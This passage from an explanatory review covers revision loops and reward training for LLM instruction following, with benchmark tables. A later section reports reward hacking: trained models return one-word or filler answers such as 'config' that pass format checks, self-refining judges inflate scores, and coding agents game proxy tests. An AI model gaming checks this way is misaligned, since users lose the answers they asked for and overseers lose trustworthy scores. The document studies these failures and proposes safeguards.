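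Ferraz and colleagues found a much smaller difference between revision and resampling. They resampled by drawing up to ten responses from Mistral 7B, varying the prompt and the temperature. With an oracle critic, resampling satisfied 81.7% of IFEval instructions and DeCRIM satisfied 80.4%. On RealInstruct, DeCRIM led 93.7% to 92.8%. These gaps are about seven and three instructions, respectively, so the methods were effectively tied.

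When Mistral judged the responses itself with the correct list of constraints, revision did better than resampling. DeCRIM scored 62.3% on IFEval and 78.5% on RealInstruct, compared with 59.5% and 76.5% for resampling. A critic's comments may prompt some improvement even when its verdicts are too unreliable to select the best response.

Several differences could explain why DVR beat resampling so clearly and DeCRIM didn't. DVR gives more detailed feedback. A failing draft for a six-constraint instruction also usually has more worth keeping than one for IFEval, where instructions average 1.4 constraints and a failing draft often has nothing to keep. The resampling baseline in DeCRIM's comparison also had more tries and more varied prompts.

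Revising is generally better than starting over when the next call is more likely to repair the current response than to produce a new one that passes. Detailed feedback makes a successful repair more likely, as Yen and colleagues found when they compared the two approaches on programming tasks, with five attempts each.

### When to stop

A loop should stop revising a response as soon as it passes a reliable set of checks. If a critic judges the responses and wrongly rejects so many good ones that the pass rate would level off below that of the first drafts, it is better not to run the loop.

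Three revisions are a sensible starting limit for responses that keep failing, with up to five attempts at a single constraint if the checks take little compute. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, most of the gain came within two to four rounds, and in McAndrews's study, the third round solved at most two more problems. DeCRIM's best scores came at round ten, so a higher limit is worth testing, though it may not help.

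A loop can stop sooner if the model repeats an earlier draft or makes no progress on the same violation twice in a row. It could then request a fresh draft or pass the instruction to another model. Switching models is worth trying because Jiang and colleagues found that different models get stuck on different questions, though they did not test switching.

The right limit also depends on how much a compliant response is worth. If a loop makes one call per failing response, the number of calls for each additional success is 1 divided by the share of failures repaired in that round. On Meeseeks, o3-mini (high) needed about three calls per success in the first revision and six in the second. Qwen2.5-72B needed six and then 18. Eighteen calls may be worth making for a contract clause that a lawyer would otherwise correct, but they are hard to justify for a social media post that its author can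 fix in a few seconds.

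## Which instructions and which models gain most

How much a loop helps depends on how bad the first drafts are. There is little to repair if nearly every draft passes, but if most drafts break several constraints at once, the loop has to fix all of them before the instruction counts as satisfied. The largest gains should come between these two extremes, and DVR's results on ComplexInstruct mostly fit that pattern. The table gives the instruction satisfaction rate for a single response, the rate with DVR, and the gain in percentage points.

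| Constraints | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.0% → 95.0% (+18.0) | 90.5% → 95.2% (+4.7) | 95.5% → 98.2% (+2.7) |
| 2 | 55.3% → 81.3% (+26.0) | 76.6% → 88.7% (+12.1) | 83.7% → 94.6% (+10.9) |
| 3 | 34.1% → 66.6% (+32.5) | 62.5% → 79.2% (+16.7) | 72.4% → 88.7% (+16.3) |
| 4 | 19.9% → 51.4% (+31.5) | 50.1% → 69.7% (+19.6) | 63.2% → 82.2% (+19.0) |
| 5 | 12.4% → 36.4% (+24.0) | 35.6% → 60.5% (+24.9) | 51.3% → 76.0% (+24.7) |
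| 6 | 6.3% → 23.4% (+17.1) | 25.3% → 49.6% (+24.3) | 35.9% → 64.2% (+28.3) |

Mistral-7B gained most at three constraints. Llama-3.1-8B's gain levelled off at five, and Llama-3.1-70B's was still growing at six, the most that Zhang and colleagues tested.

DVR doubles Llama-3.1-8B's compliance and triples Mistral-7B's, as reported in the paper's abstract, but only on the longest instructions. On instructions with one constraint, the relative increases were 5% for Llama and 23% for Mistral.

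Ratios also make gains look larger for models that start low. On requests with six constraints, DVR multiplied Mistral's compliance rate by 3.7 and the 70B model's by 1.8, but it produced 17 more compliant answers per 100 requests with Mistral and 28 more with the 70B model. The absolute gain matters more to a developer who has to deliver compliant text, and 77 of every 100 Mistral answers would still break at least one constraint.

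The weaker model did improve more on individual constraints. If the six constraints were equally hard and independent, Mistral's rates would mean that it met each one 63.1% of the time without DVR and 78.5% with it, a gain of 15 points. The 70B model's rates would mean 84.3% and 92.9%, a gain of nine points. Much of Mistral's progress doesn't show in the instruction satisfaction rate, because Zhang and colleagues found that its typical response went from meeting four of the six constraints to meeting five.

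### Length and keywords

Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy for each type of constraint. This table covers the two newer Llama models, with DVR's store of examples empty at the start.

| Constraint type | Llama-3.1-8B | Failures removed | Llama-3.1-70B | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 68.6% → 83.9% | 49% | 80.5% → 90.2% | 50% |
| Response language | 82.0% → 89.3% | 41% | 90.8% → 94.3% | 38% |
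| Upper and lower case | 83.0% → 90.0% | 41% | 80.2% → 96.2% | 81% |
| Required opening or ending | 84.1% → 91.8% | 48% | 89.4% → 95.9% | 62% |
| Format | 84.7% → 92.4% | 50% | 90.5% → 95.6% | 53% |
| Keywords and letter counts | 84.9% → 88.8% | 25% | 87.9% → 92.1% | 34% |
| Postscripts and placeholders | 86.3% → 96.2% | 72% | 97.1% → 98.1% | 37% |
| No commas | 97.0% → 98.3% | 43% | 98.4% → 98.4% | 0% |

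Length was the hardest instruction type for both 8B Llama models. For Mistral, only the comma ban was harder, and for the 70B model, length tied with letter case. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training data contains few length limits, and that a model has to plan for a limit from the first sentence. DVR fixed about half of the length failures for both models in the table, but length still had the lowest compliance.

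Keyword instructions caused fewer failures at first, but those failures were harder to fix, and DVR removed only a quarter to a third of them. This may be because the category includes rules on how often a letter may appear, which are awkward to satisfy by editing.

Model size made the most difference on letter-case instructions. DVR removed 81% of the 70B model's failures, about twice the share it removed for Llama-3.1-8B. The tool gives both models the same list of offending words, so the larger model was probably better at acting on it.

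Zhang and colleagues tested only Mistral on IFEval, where DVR raised its instruction satisfaction rate from 47.3% to 60.4%. Resampling with the same tools reached 53.2%, so picking the best of several responses could account for nearly half of the gain. DVR removed 25% of the failures on IFEval, compared with 78% on ComplexInstruct instructions with one constraint and 58% on those with two. IFEval instructions have one to three constraints, so the number of constraints alone doesn't explain the gap. The team built ComplexInstruct and DVR's tools around the same 21 constraint types, while IFEval has 25.

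### An 8B model against GPT-4-Turbo

Zhang and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B with DVR outperforms GPT-4-Turbo. The comparison is uneven because GPT-4-Turbo's prompt had no examples, while the prompt for DVR's drafts had five. Their training experiment, described below, includes Llama's scores without examples.

| Constraints | GPT-4-Turbo, no examples | Llama-3.1-8B, no examples | Llama-3.1-8B, five examples | Llama-3.1-8B with DVR |
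|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 62.5% | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| 3 | 78.8% | 23.2% | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| 6 | 42.6% | 6.3% | 25.3% | 49.6% |

DVR and GPT-4-Turbo tie on instructions with up to three constraints, and DVR leads by 7.0 points at six. Five examples alone raised Llama's score at six constraints by 19.0 points. Examples would probably help GPT-4-Turbo less, since it started much higher, but a gain of 7.0 points would close the gap. GPT-4-Turbo also answered only once, while DVR could revise its answer many times.

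A better comparison is with Llama-3.1-70B, which received the same five examples. Llama-3.1-8B with DVR satisfied 49.6% of six-constraint instructions, while a single response from the 70B model satisfied 35.9%. The 70B model was a compressed version, which may have slightly reduced its accuracy, but a 14-point lead is large. So a small model with good checks can beat a single draft from a much larger one. The larger model reached 64.2% when it also used DVR.

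### Newer models under a strict checker

*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of early 2026 on a harder kind of task. Its 200 cases require a model to answer questions by calling software tools, under an average of seven types of constraint per case. These constraints may limit resources such as the number of tool calls, fix the order of calls or the parameters a tool accepts, or restrict the final answer's length, format or content. Code checks every step, and after a violation it returns detailed feedback and asks for a revision.

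A case counts as perfectly solved if the model never broke a constraint. A looser measure also accepts cases where the model broke a constraint and then corrected it. Feedback comes only after a violation, so the difference between the two measures is a good estimate of what the checker added. Both measures are averaged over three runs with the models' extended reasoning switched on.

| | No violations | Including corrected violations | Difference (points) |
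|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.83% | 34.17% | 19.34 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 10.67% | 24.83% | 14.16 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.67% | 21.33% | 13.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.00% | 18.00% | 9.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.50% | 19.33% | 8.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.17% | 24.50% | 6.33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.50% | 22.83% | 6.33 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 14.83% | 20.33% | 5.50 |
| o3 | 8.17% | 11.83% | 3.66 |

The first column predicts the last poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Seed-2.0-Pro solved the same share of cases without violations, but Claude gained more than three times as much from the feedback. The main difference is how often models fix the errors the checker reports. Claude corrected 65.36% of its errors and o3 only 18.57%, although both received the same kind of detailed message. GPT-5.2 broke fewer constraints than Claude but corrected its violations less often, and finished almost ten points lower.

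A developer choosing a model for a revision loop should therefore measure its repair rate directly. Ranking the models by their first drafts would have put GPT-5.2 ahead of Claude here.

Extended reasoning raised the correction rate for four models, including Claude, but lowered it for some others. Ye and colleagues suggest that some models use the extra reasoning to defend a wrong approach. When fixing one parameter, Claude and Kimi sometimes changed others that were already correct.

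Even the best result, 34.17%, is low, partly because mistakes are harder to correct in tool use than in writing. A model can rewrite an overlong paragraph, but if it exceeds the permitted number of exchanges, the task ends. Models also often broke the response constraints, which are closer to ordinary writing tasks, typically by summarising a tool's output and leaving out an element the user had required.

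### What late-2026 models still get wrong

Newer models leave much less to repair on the standard tests than Mistral-7B did. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published scores for several open models with roughly 100 to 120 billion weights, including one they trained at Amazon.

| | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air | 95.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 93.4% | 76.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 91.3% | 68.6% |
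| GPT-OSS | 88.9% | 69.0% |
| Solar-Open | 88.0% | 57.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 83.0% | 33.6% |

Some of these figures come from the models' developers, so small differences mean little. The highest scores on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard, are 83.3% for Grok 4.3 and 82.9% for both Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3. In 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

For a model like Rufus-Air, even a revision loop that repaired every failure could add only 4.6 points on IFEval, or about 25 of the 541 instructions. On IFBench, the best model, Grok 4.3, still fails about 50 of 300. If one revision repaired 36% of those failures, the same share as for o3-mini on Meeseeks, Grok 4.3 would rise to about 89%. The real figure could be lower if the remaining failures are harder to repair.

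The IFBench failures are probably concentrated in rules about individual words and sentences. An 8B model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained on constraints scored at least 89% on each of the four IFEval categories they list, but only 48.1% on IFBench's word constraints and 36.7% on its sentence constraints. One of their examples requires each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Code can find the first word that breaks such a rule, but changing that word may require rewriting everything after it.

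Compliance has far more room to improve when many rules apply at once. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OctoBench*, tested coding agents on 217 tasks with an average of 33 checks each, covering rules from the user, the project's files and the agent software. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, passing 85.6% of checks, but it passed every check in only 28.1% of tasks. That works out to roughly six missed checks per failed task, so a loop would have to repair several violations without breaking the many rules the agent had followed.

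Models are also weak at following rules that go against their habits. *Harness-IF* (2026) compared compliance with such rules to overall compliance for 12 leading models on coding tasks.

Every model complied less often with the rules that opposed its defaults, scoring 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on them than overall. The hard rules were also largely the same across models, so handing a failed response to a different model may not help much with them.

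### Training with the checker as the reward

The same checks can also be used to train the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program gives each one a score (the reward), and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Pyatkin and colleagues used code checks as the reward, with 16 answers per prompt. Besides the rise on IFEval, their 8B model's score on IFBench rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, although the training data contained none of IFBench's constraint types.

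Compliance with IFEval's length constraints rose from 68.6% to 89.3%. Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training on up to three, even though the test instructions have no more than three. When the researchers left out one category of constraint at a time, the IFEval score fell most without length or keywords, which were also the two weakest categories after DVR.

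Because code can reward only the constraints it can check, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, combined it with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that judged constraints such as style. They trained an 8B model on about 22,000 instructions, averaging 6.2 constraints each, then repeated the training with different verifiers. CFBench tests models on 1,000 Chinese prompts with ten categories of constraint.

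| Reward during training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4% | 63.0% |
| Code only | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Model judges every constraint | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| Code and model judge | 84.5% | 72.0% |

Training with a reward based only on code checks raised the IFEval score but lowered the CFBench score by four points. About 78% of the constraints in the training data needed a judge, so the code-only reward didn't cover them.

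Before training, Peng and colleagues found that the model's pass rate on IFEval's checks was over 20 points higher when only one of 64 answers had to pass than when it gave a single answer. The model could already write many of the compliant answers, and training made it more likely to write them on the first try. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a general pattern, in which training preserves much of the gain from repeated sampling with less computation per answer.

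Training still helps models that already follow instructions well. Chang and colleagues rewarded their model only when an answer met every requirement, a criterion that matches the instruction satisfaction rate. This stage raised IFEval from 90.5% to 94.5%, IFBench from 63.8% to 77.8%, and AdvancedIF from 45.5% to 62.9%. Scores rose by 3.2 points on science questions and fell by 1.2 points on competition maths.

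Training therefore reduces the need for a check-and-revise loop, mostly on short instructions with familiar constraints. After this training stage, the Amazon model still failed more than a fifth of IFBench and over a third of AdvancedIF.

Training and revision can work together. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mix of ordinary requests and requests to rewrite an existing answer to meet a new constraint. Compared with training on ordinary requests alone, this raised its IFBench score on ordinary requests from 45.9% to 54.8% and its score on rewriting from 71.7% to 72.9%. None of these training studies tested the trained model in a full loop with feedback on its failures, so how much the loop would still add is unknown.

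### Training on revised answers

Zhang and colleagues tried an approach that takes less compute. They paired each original response with DVR's revision and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer the revision. They then tested the model with no loop and no examples in the prompt.

| Constraints | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained |
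|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 85.0% | 62.5% | 83.7% |
| 3 | 23.8% | 47.0% | 23.2% | 55.6% |
| 6 | 3.7% | 12.9% | 6.3% | 17.0% |

After training, both models kept part of the benefit without any checking at inference. But at six constraints, Llama scored only 17.0% after training, compared with 49.6% with DVR and 25.3% with five examples and no training. A developer using that model would do better to start with the examples. For Mistral, training beat the examples at every level.

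The choice of training pairs may have limited the gain on long instructions. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if the share of constraints met differed by more than 0.4. Fixing one constraint is enough when the instruction has one or two, but when it has six, the revision must meet at least three more than the original. The training data therefore excluded revisions that went from meeting five constraints to meeting all six. A lower threshold for long instructions would be easy to test.

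It probably helps that the answers came from the model itself. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open model, describes preference training with another model as judge. When the open model learned from answers it produced during training, its IFEval score matched the score from reinforcement learning with code checks. Training on a fixed set of preference pairs did not change its score.

### Constraints that depend on each other, conflict or have no checker

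DVR's gains come from constraints that are independent and compatible, with a tool to check each one. Many real instructions don't meet these conditions. *LIFT* (2026) points out that even IFEval and IFBench check every constraint against the whole response. But a user may want an introduction under 50 words and a longer body. A checker for that has to find the introduction first, and moving a sentence between the two parts during revision can change the results for both.

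Other constraints apply only under a condition, such as a disclaimer that must appear if the text quotes a price. The formulas in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* can express such conditions, but neither its experiments nor DVR's measure how well models repair violations of linked constraints. The nearest evidence is from CCTU, where some tools can be called only after another tool. Ye and colleagues report that models left many violations of such rules uncorrected, even though the feedback identified the missing call.

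When constraints contradict each other, someone has to decide which one takes priority before the loop starts. If a project's rules outrank the user's request, for example, the developer can remove the user's conflicting constraint from the list of checks. Ding and colleagues built a separate set of 32 tasks to study such conflicts, each with one contradiction between two sources of instructions, and recorded which source the agent followed.

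Constraints with no checker are probably the most common of these cases. In *Harness-IF*, code alone could settle only 13.3% of the verdicts, and a model judge took part in the rest. Training may suit such constraints better than a loop, where each false reject can spoil an answer a user is waiting for, because occasional errors partly average out over thousands of training examples. However, a judge's consistent biases would not average out, and the model could learn them.

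*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives some support for this. Its reward came entirely from model judges using automatically written checklists, and training raised the IFEval score from 73.9% to 84.2% with a smaller judge and 85.0% with a larger one. But IFEval contains only constraints that code can check, so the result doesn't show that a model trained this way gets better at being funny or mean on request.

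## Passing the checks without answering the request well

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of how vaccines work that has fewer than 20 words and includes the word "antibodies". The draft explains this well but has 30 words. The revision reads "Vaccines are useful, and antibodies are interesting." It has seven words and contains the keyword, so it passes both checks, but it no longer explains how vaccines work. DVR would return this revision to the user and store it as an example for later revisions, because its format tools never compare a response with the question.

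Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving the goal behind it. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a model to explain a Python function without repeating any word more than five times. The model, which had been trained with code checks as its reward, answered "config" and passed. Before that training, it had explained the function in three sentences and also passed, so a real explanation could meet the constraint.

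### What happened to quality in DVR and DeCRIM

Zhang and colleagues checked whether DVR made responses harder to read or less fluent. They measured readability, perplexity (how hard a text is for a language model to predict; lower values suggest more fluent text) and coherence (usually the similarity in meaning between neighbouring sentences). The table compares single responses with DVR's on ComplexInstruct.

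| | Readability | Perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.24 → 61.93 | 18.22 → 18.95 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.77 → 63.58 | 18.49 → 18.08 | 0.57 → 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.43 → 62.75 | 19.68 → 18.30 | 0.62 → 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61.96 → 63.51 | 17.99 → 18.04 | 0.64 → 0.63 |

These changes are small and go in both directions. On CoDI, perplexity rose by 5% to 13% for the three models tested, while the other measures barely changed.

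None of the three measures depends on the request, so a clear, fluent essay on the wrong subject would score as well as one on the right subject. About 57% of Llama-3.1-8B's drafts on ComplexInstruct also met every constraint and needed no revision. If the averages include those drafts, they understate any change in the revised responses by more than half.

Zhang and colleagues argue that DVR preserves fluency because it doesn't change the model's weights. That is plausible, but the model can still delete the useful part of an answer.

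Ferraz and colleagues came closer to measuring whether DeCRIM's revisions answered the request. They used Prometheus-2, an open judge model, to compare each revised response with its draft and choose the one that better followed the instructions and answered the question. They presented each pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the choice changed with the order. Each table cell gives the share of revised responses that the judge rated better than the draft, then the share it rated worse.

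| Constraint list | Critic | RealInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Mistral itself (Self-Refine) | 22.1% / 21.2% | 21.3% / 20.8% |
| Mistral's own | Mistral itself | 36.7% / 22.4% | 17.1% / 30.6% |
| Mistral's own | fine-tuned Mistral | 37.1% / 22.0% | 17.1% / 29.5% |
| correct list | Mistral itself | 24.0% / 24.0% | 17.6% / 28.1% |
| correct list | fine-tuned Mistral | 34.3% / 22.2% | 18.2% / 30.9% |
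| correct list | GPT-4 | not tested | 13.8% / 34.6% |
| correct list | oracle | 33.3% / 22.2% | 20.4% / 30.6% |

On RealInstruct, DeCRIM's revisions won more often than they lost in every configuration except one, where wins and losses tied. On IFEval, they lost more often in every configuration. With the oracle, about 70 RealInstruct drafts needed revision, so the percentages amount to roughly 23 wins and 16 losses, a difference that could be due to chance. On IFEval, they amount to about 44 wins and 66 losses, which is less likely to be due to chance.

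Better compliance did not reliably produce better answers. When Mistral did every step itself on RealInstruct, compliance fell by 1.6 points, but the revised answers were clearly better. With GPT-4 as the critic on IFEval, compliance rose by 8.1 points, but the revised answers had their worst quality result.

Ferraz and colleagues suggest that IFEval's harder constraints, some of them unachievable, lead to many revisions, which can damage a response. The constraints themselves may also lower quality, since a text without commas may read badly even if it needed no revision. Revision alone probably doesn't explain the losses, because Self-Refine, which revises without checking individual constraints, won as often as it lost on IFEval.

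### When the critic is also the grader

DVR's 21 tools cover the same 21 constraint types that determine its score on ComplexInstruct. This is a fair way to measure compliance with a comma ban, because counting commas shows whether the response complied. But the score doesn't measure harm to the rest of the answer, and if the loop and the grader use the same faulty check, a response that wrongly passes it is counted as a success.

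The overlap is more serious when a language model does the judging. On RealInstruct, GPT-4-Turbo was both DeCRIM's oracle critic and the judge of the final responses. If GPT-4-Turbo wrongly rejects a response, the loop keeps revising it until GPT-4-Turbo accepts it, and the score rises without any real improvement. If it wrongly accepts a response, it will probably make the same mistake when judging the final version. The 93.7% satisfaction rate with the oracle therefore mainly shows how well Mistral can satisfy GPT-4-Turbo.

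DeCRIM's fine-tuned critic isn't fully independent either, because it was trained on GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts. When Mistral listed the constraints itself, this critic raised compliance by 3.7 points on RealInstruct but only 0.7 on IFEval, where code did the grading. Shared bias could explain part of that difference, although IFEval's constraints were also less familiar to the critic.

As a safeguard, RealInstruct instructs its judge to mark a constraint as failed if the response doesn't perform the main task, for example if it gives an overview when the user wanted a complete story. The sentence about vaccines, which IFEval's code would pass, should therefore fail on RealInstruct.

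An independent test would need a grader from outside the loop, preferably people for at least a sample of the responses. The grader would see the request with the first draft and the revision, unlabeled and in random order, and would rate how well each answers the request, separately from whether it meets the constraints. The test should report results only for revised responses, apart from a comparison group of first drafts that met the same constraints. That group would show how much the constraints lower quality without any revision.

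### High scores for empty answers in 2026

Yoon and colleagues measured quality and compliance separately on IFBench in October 2026. They used code to check whether each answer met the constraints. To measure quality, they had three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rate each answer from 1 to 10 for qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth, and averaged the ratings.

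The leading models answered well when given only the request. Adding a constraint lowered the quality of their answers, and the drop was largest for the models with the highest compliance. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 without a constraint. When the response also had to contain exactly five numbers, the model wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00, although IFBench counts that answer as a success. The public IFBench leaderboard uses only the compliance score, so a high position there doesn't show that a model gives useful answers under constraints.

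The researchers then trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using code checks as the reward. Only GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality in this part. The table shows averages over five model setups.

| | Instructions satisfied | Quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Trained on code checks | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| Trained with CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

Among responses that changed from failing to passing, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points. Meeting a difficult constraint could explain some of that drop. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed both before and after training, so the training made answers worse even where there was no violation to fix.

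The researchers' remedy, CALIF, also measures how likely the response would be if the model had seen only the request. "Config" is an unlikely answer to a request for an explanation. CALIF calculates the same likelihood for two reference answers from the untrained model, one written with the constraints and one without. A response earns a bonus if it meets at least one constraint and its likelihood falls between those two values. It earns nothing if its likelihood is above both.

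The upper limit matters because repetitive text is also easy to predict. When the researchers simply rewarded higher likelihood, one model's answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens (words or pieces of words) and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Perplexity, which falls as likelihood rises, dropped from about 4.5 to 2.0, which would normally suggest more fluent text. DVR's steady perplexity is therefore weak evidence that its answers stayed useful.

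CALIF kept quality steady but lost more than half of the gain in compliance. Yoon and colleagues also tested it on three benchmarks that cover both content and format. CALIF beat the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on code checks alone beat them in 14.

### Putting the content into the score

*LIFT* instead makes the content one of the requirements. Each task in its test set, LIFT-Bench, asks for a document on a given topic, usually with an outline, and most constraints apply to a single section. For example, in a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section has to be in German, describe the origins of the event and use the word "tournament" at least three times. Code checks the language and how often the word appears, while a judge model checks the content. In documents with an outline, following the outline counts for 10% of the score and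 the other constraints for 90%.

GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 on documents with an outline, but 0.71 on tasks where the constraints applied to the whole response, even though those tasks have far fewer constraints. The number of constraints alone therefore doesn't determine difficulty.

The judge worked much better when it saw only the passage that a constraint applied to. In 305 cases labelled by humans, 78 of which violated the constraint, Gemma-4-31B caught 10 violations when given the whole document and 33 when given just the relevant passage. This change is easy to make in any loop with a critic, but the judge still missed more than half of the violations. It would almost certainly fail a one-word document, but it might pass a section that treats its subject superficially.

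The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFBench's training set, with rewards only for what code can check. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 18. When asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appeared more than four times, the model wrote only "China" and received full marks. By the end of training, 38% of its answers had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8.

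Training the same model on LIFT's own tasks, which reward content, prevented the collapse, and no high-scoring answer was that short. But the model's score on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar format constraints, rose only from 27.0% to 27.8%, compared with 43.0% after training on IFBench's set.

### Why a loop is less prone to collapse than training

These training results don't show that a revision loop would do the same damage. Training rewards a model over tens of thousands of prompts, so the model learns to repeat a shortcut that works. A revision loop doesn't change the model's weights, and it usually starts from a draft that answers the question, which gives the model useful content to keep.

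A loop can't repair an empty answer that passes its checks. If DeepSeek V4 Pro's first draft is "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", a loop that checks only for five numbers will return it unrevised. Models that tend to give such answers therefore need a check on content, even if they rarely violate a constraint.

### Rising scores inside a loop

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) provided the first direct evidence of reward hacking in a revision loop. The study started with 23 college application essays written by people. For five rounds, one copy of a model scored each essay and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. Both copies followed the same guide to grammar, depth, detail and style. People with a humanities background also scored the essays using this guide, without seeing the earlier versions.

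With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but human scores rose in the later rounds. People saw GPT-3.5's essays improve throughout only on grammar. On the other three criteria, improvement stopped after one round or reversed in the last few.

A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time, and had no influence on the revisions, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was also no longer statistically significant when the judge and the writer saw different numbers of earlier versions. Pan and colleagues suggest that the judge and the writer miss the same flaws because they use the same model. But the separate copy was the same model too, so the shared history of earlier versions must have caused a large part of the gap.

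These are old models, and essay quality is more open to interpretation than a sentence limit. The evidence for newer systems comes from other tasks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that repeatedly rewrite code to improve a score. In 73.8% of runs that optimised programs for graphics processors, and 46.8% of runs on a set of algorithm problems, the score on an easy-to-run test improved but performance on the real task did not. An agent has a reason to keep looking for shortcuts when its score has no upper limit, and much less reason when the loop stops once a response passes.

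Wu and Raghunathan found a similar pattern in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (May 2026) when Qwen3-8B judged and revised its own solutions to hard maths problems. Over 20 rounds, the verifier's scores rose while accuracy stagnated. A model can find errors more easily when it has the correct solution, so to address this they gave the solution to one copy of the verifier and trained another copy, which didn't have it, to produce the same verdicts and feedback.

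When the trained and untrained verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the solutions accepted by the trained one were three to five times as likely to be correct. On the easier of two sets of hard problems, the loop's final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On the most difficult science questions, it was 21.0% with the trained verifier and 2.1% with the untrained one. Part of the benefit came from better feedback. When the researchers supplied the true verdicts in every condition, the trained verifier's comments still added 3.2 points over the untrained one's.

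Applying this to writing would be harder, because most writing requests have no single correct answer. A company with an archive of approved responses might use those as references, but Wu and Raghunathan tested only maths and science.

### Protecting the answer during revision

The simplest safeguard is to add "answers the user's question" to the list of constraints and have a critic check it. This should catch gross failures such as "config", but a pass-or-fail verdict can miss a gradual decline. A stricter loop would also score quality and accept a new version R2 only if

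m(R2) > m(R) and q(R2) ≥ q(R0) − d

As before, m is the number of constraints met and R is the current version. R0 is the first draft, q is a score for how well the text answers the request, and d is a small allowance for noise in the judge. The comparison should be with the first draft because small losses add up. If each of five revisions lost half a point, no single loss would look serious compared with the previous version, but the final answer would be 2.5 points worse than the first draft.

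Yoon and colleagues' training experiments suggest that a quality score helps. They gave a bonus to answers that met a constraint and also scored well with a judge model. With a stronger judge, the two models they tested scored 5.43 and 5.32 for quality, compared with 5.23 and 4.95 under CALIF. The result is somewhat circular because the judge used the same prompt as the final evaluation. Nobody has tested the acceptance rule above in a revision loop.

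The quality judge should see only the request and one response, without the earlier versions or the feedback, as in Pan and colleagues' separate scoring. But when the loop uses the judge's scores to choose which revisions to keep, it will tend to select responses that the judge overrates. To find out whether the whole system works, a developer therefore needs another judge, or people, to rate a sample of the final answers.

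Smaller edits give the model fewer chances to damage a draft. In the vaccine example, the draft needed to be 11 words shorter, but the revision was 23 words shorter and replaced most of the remaining text. A program could flag any revision that cuts far more than the feedback asked for, and the prompt could include an instruction to leave compliant sentences alone. The evidence for this is indirect, because Ferraz and colleagues found that many revisions can hurt quality but did not compare small edits with full rewrites. Some constraints, such as a change of language, require a full rewrite.

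The last option is to return the original draft when every compliant version is worse, but this gives up compliance. With the oracle critic on IFEval, DeCRIM satisfied about 110 more instructions than the baseline, and the judge preferred the draft to the revision in about 66 cases. Returning the draft in all these cases could cut the gain from 20.3 points to as little as 8.1. If the limit is only a preference, as with the length of an email, the better draft is usually worth keeping. If a form rejects anything over 500 characters, a longer draft is useless, and the loop should try another revision or ask a person to shorten it.
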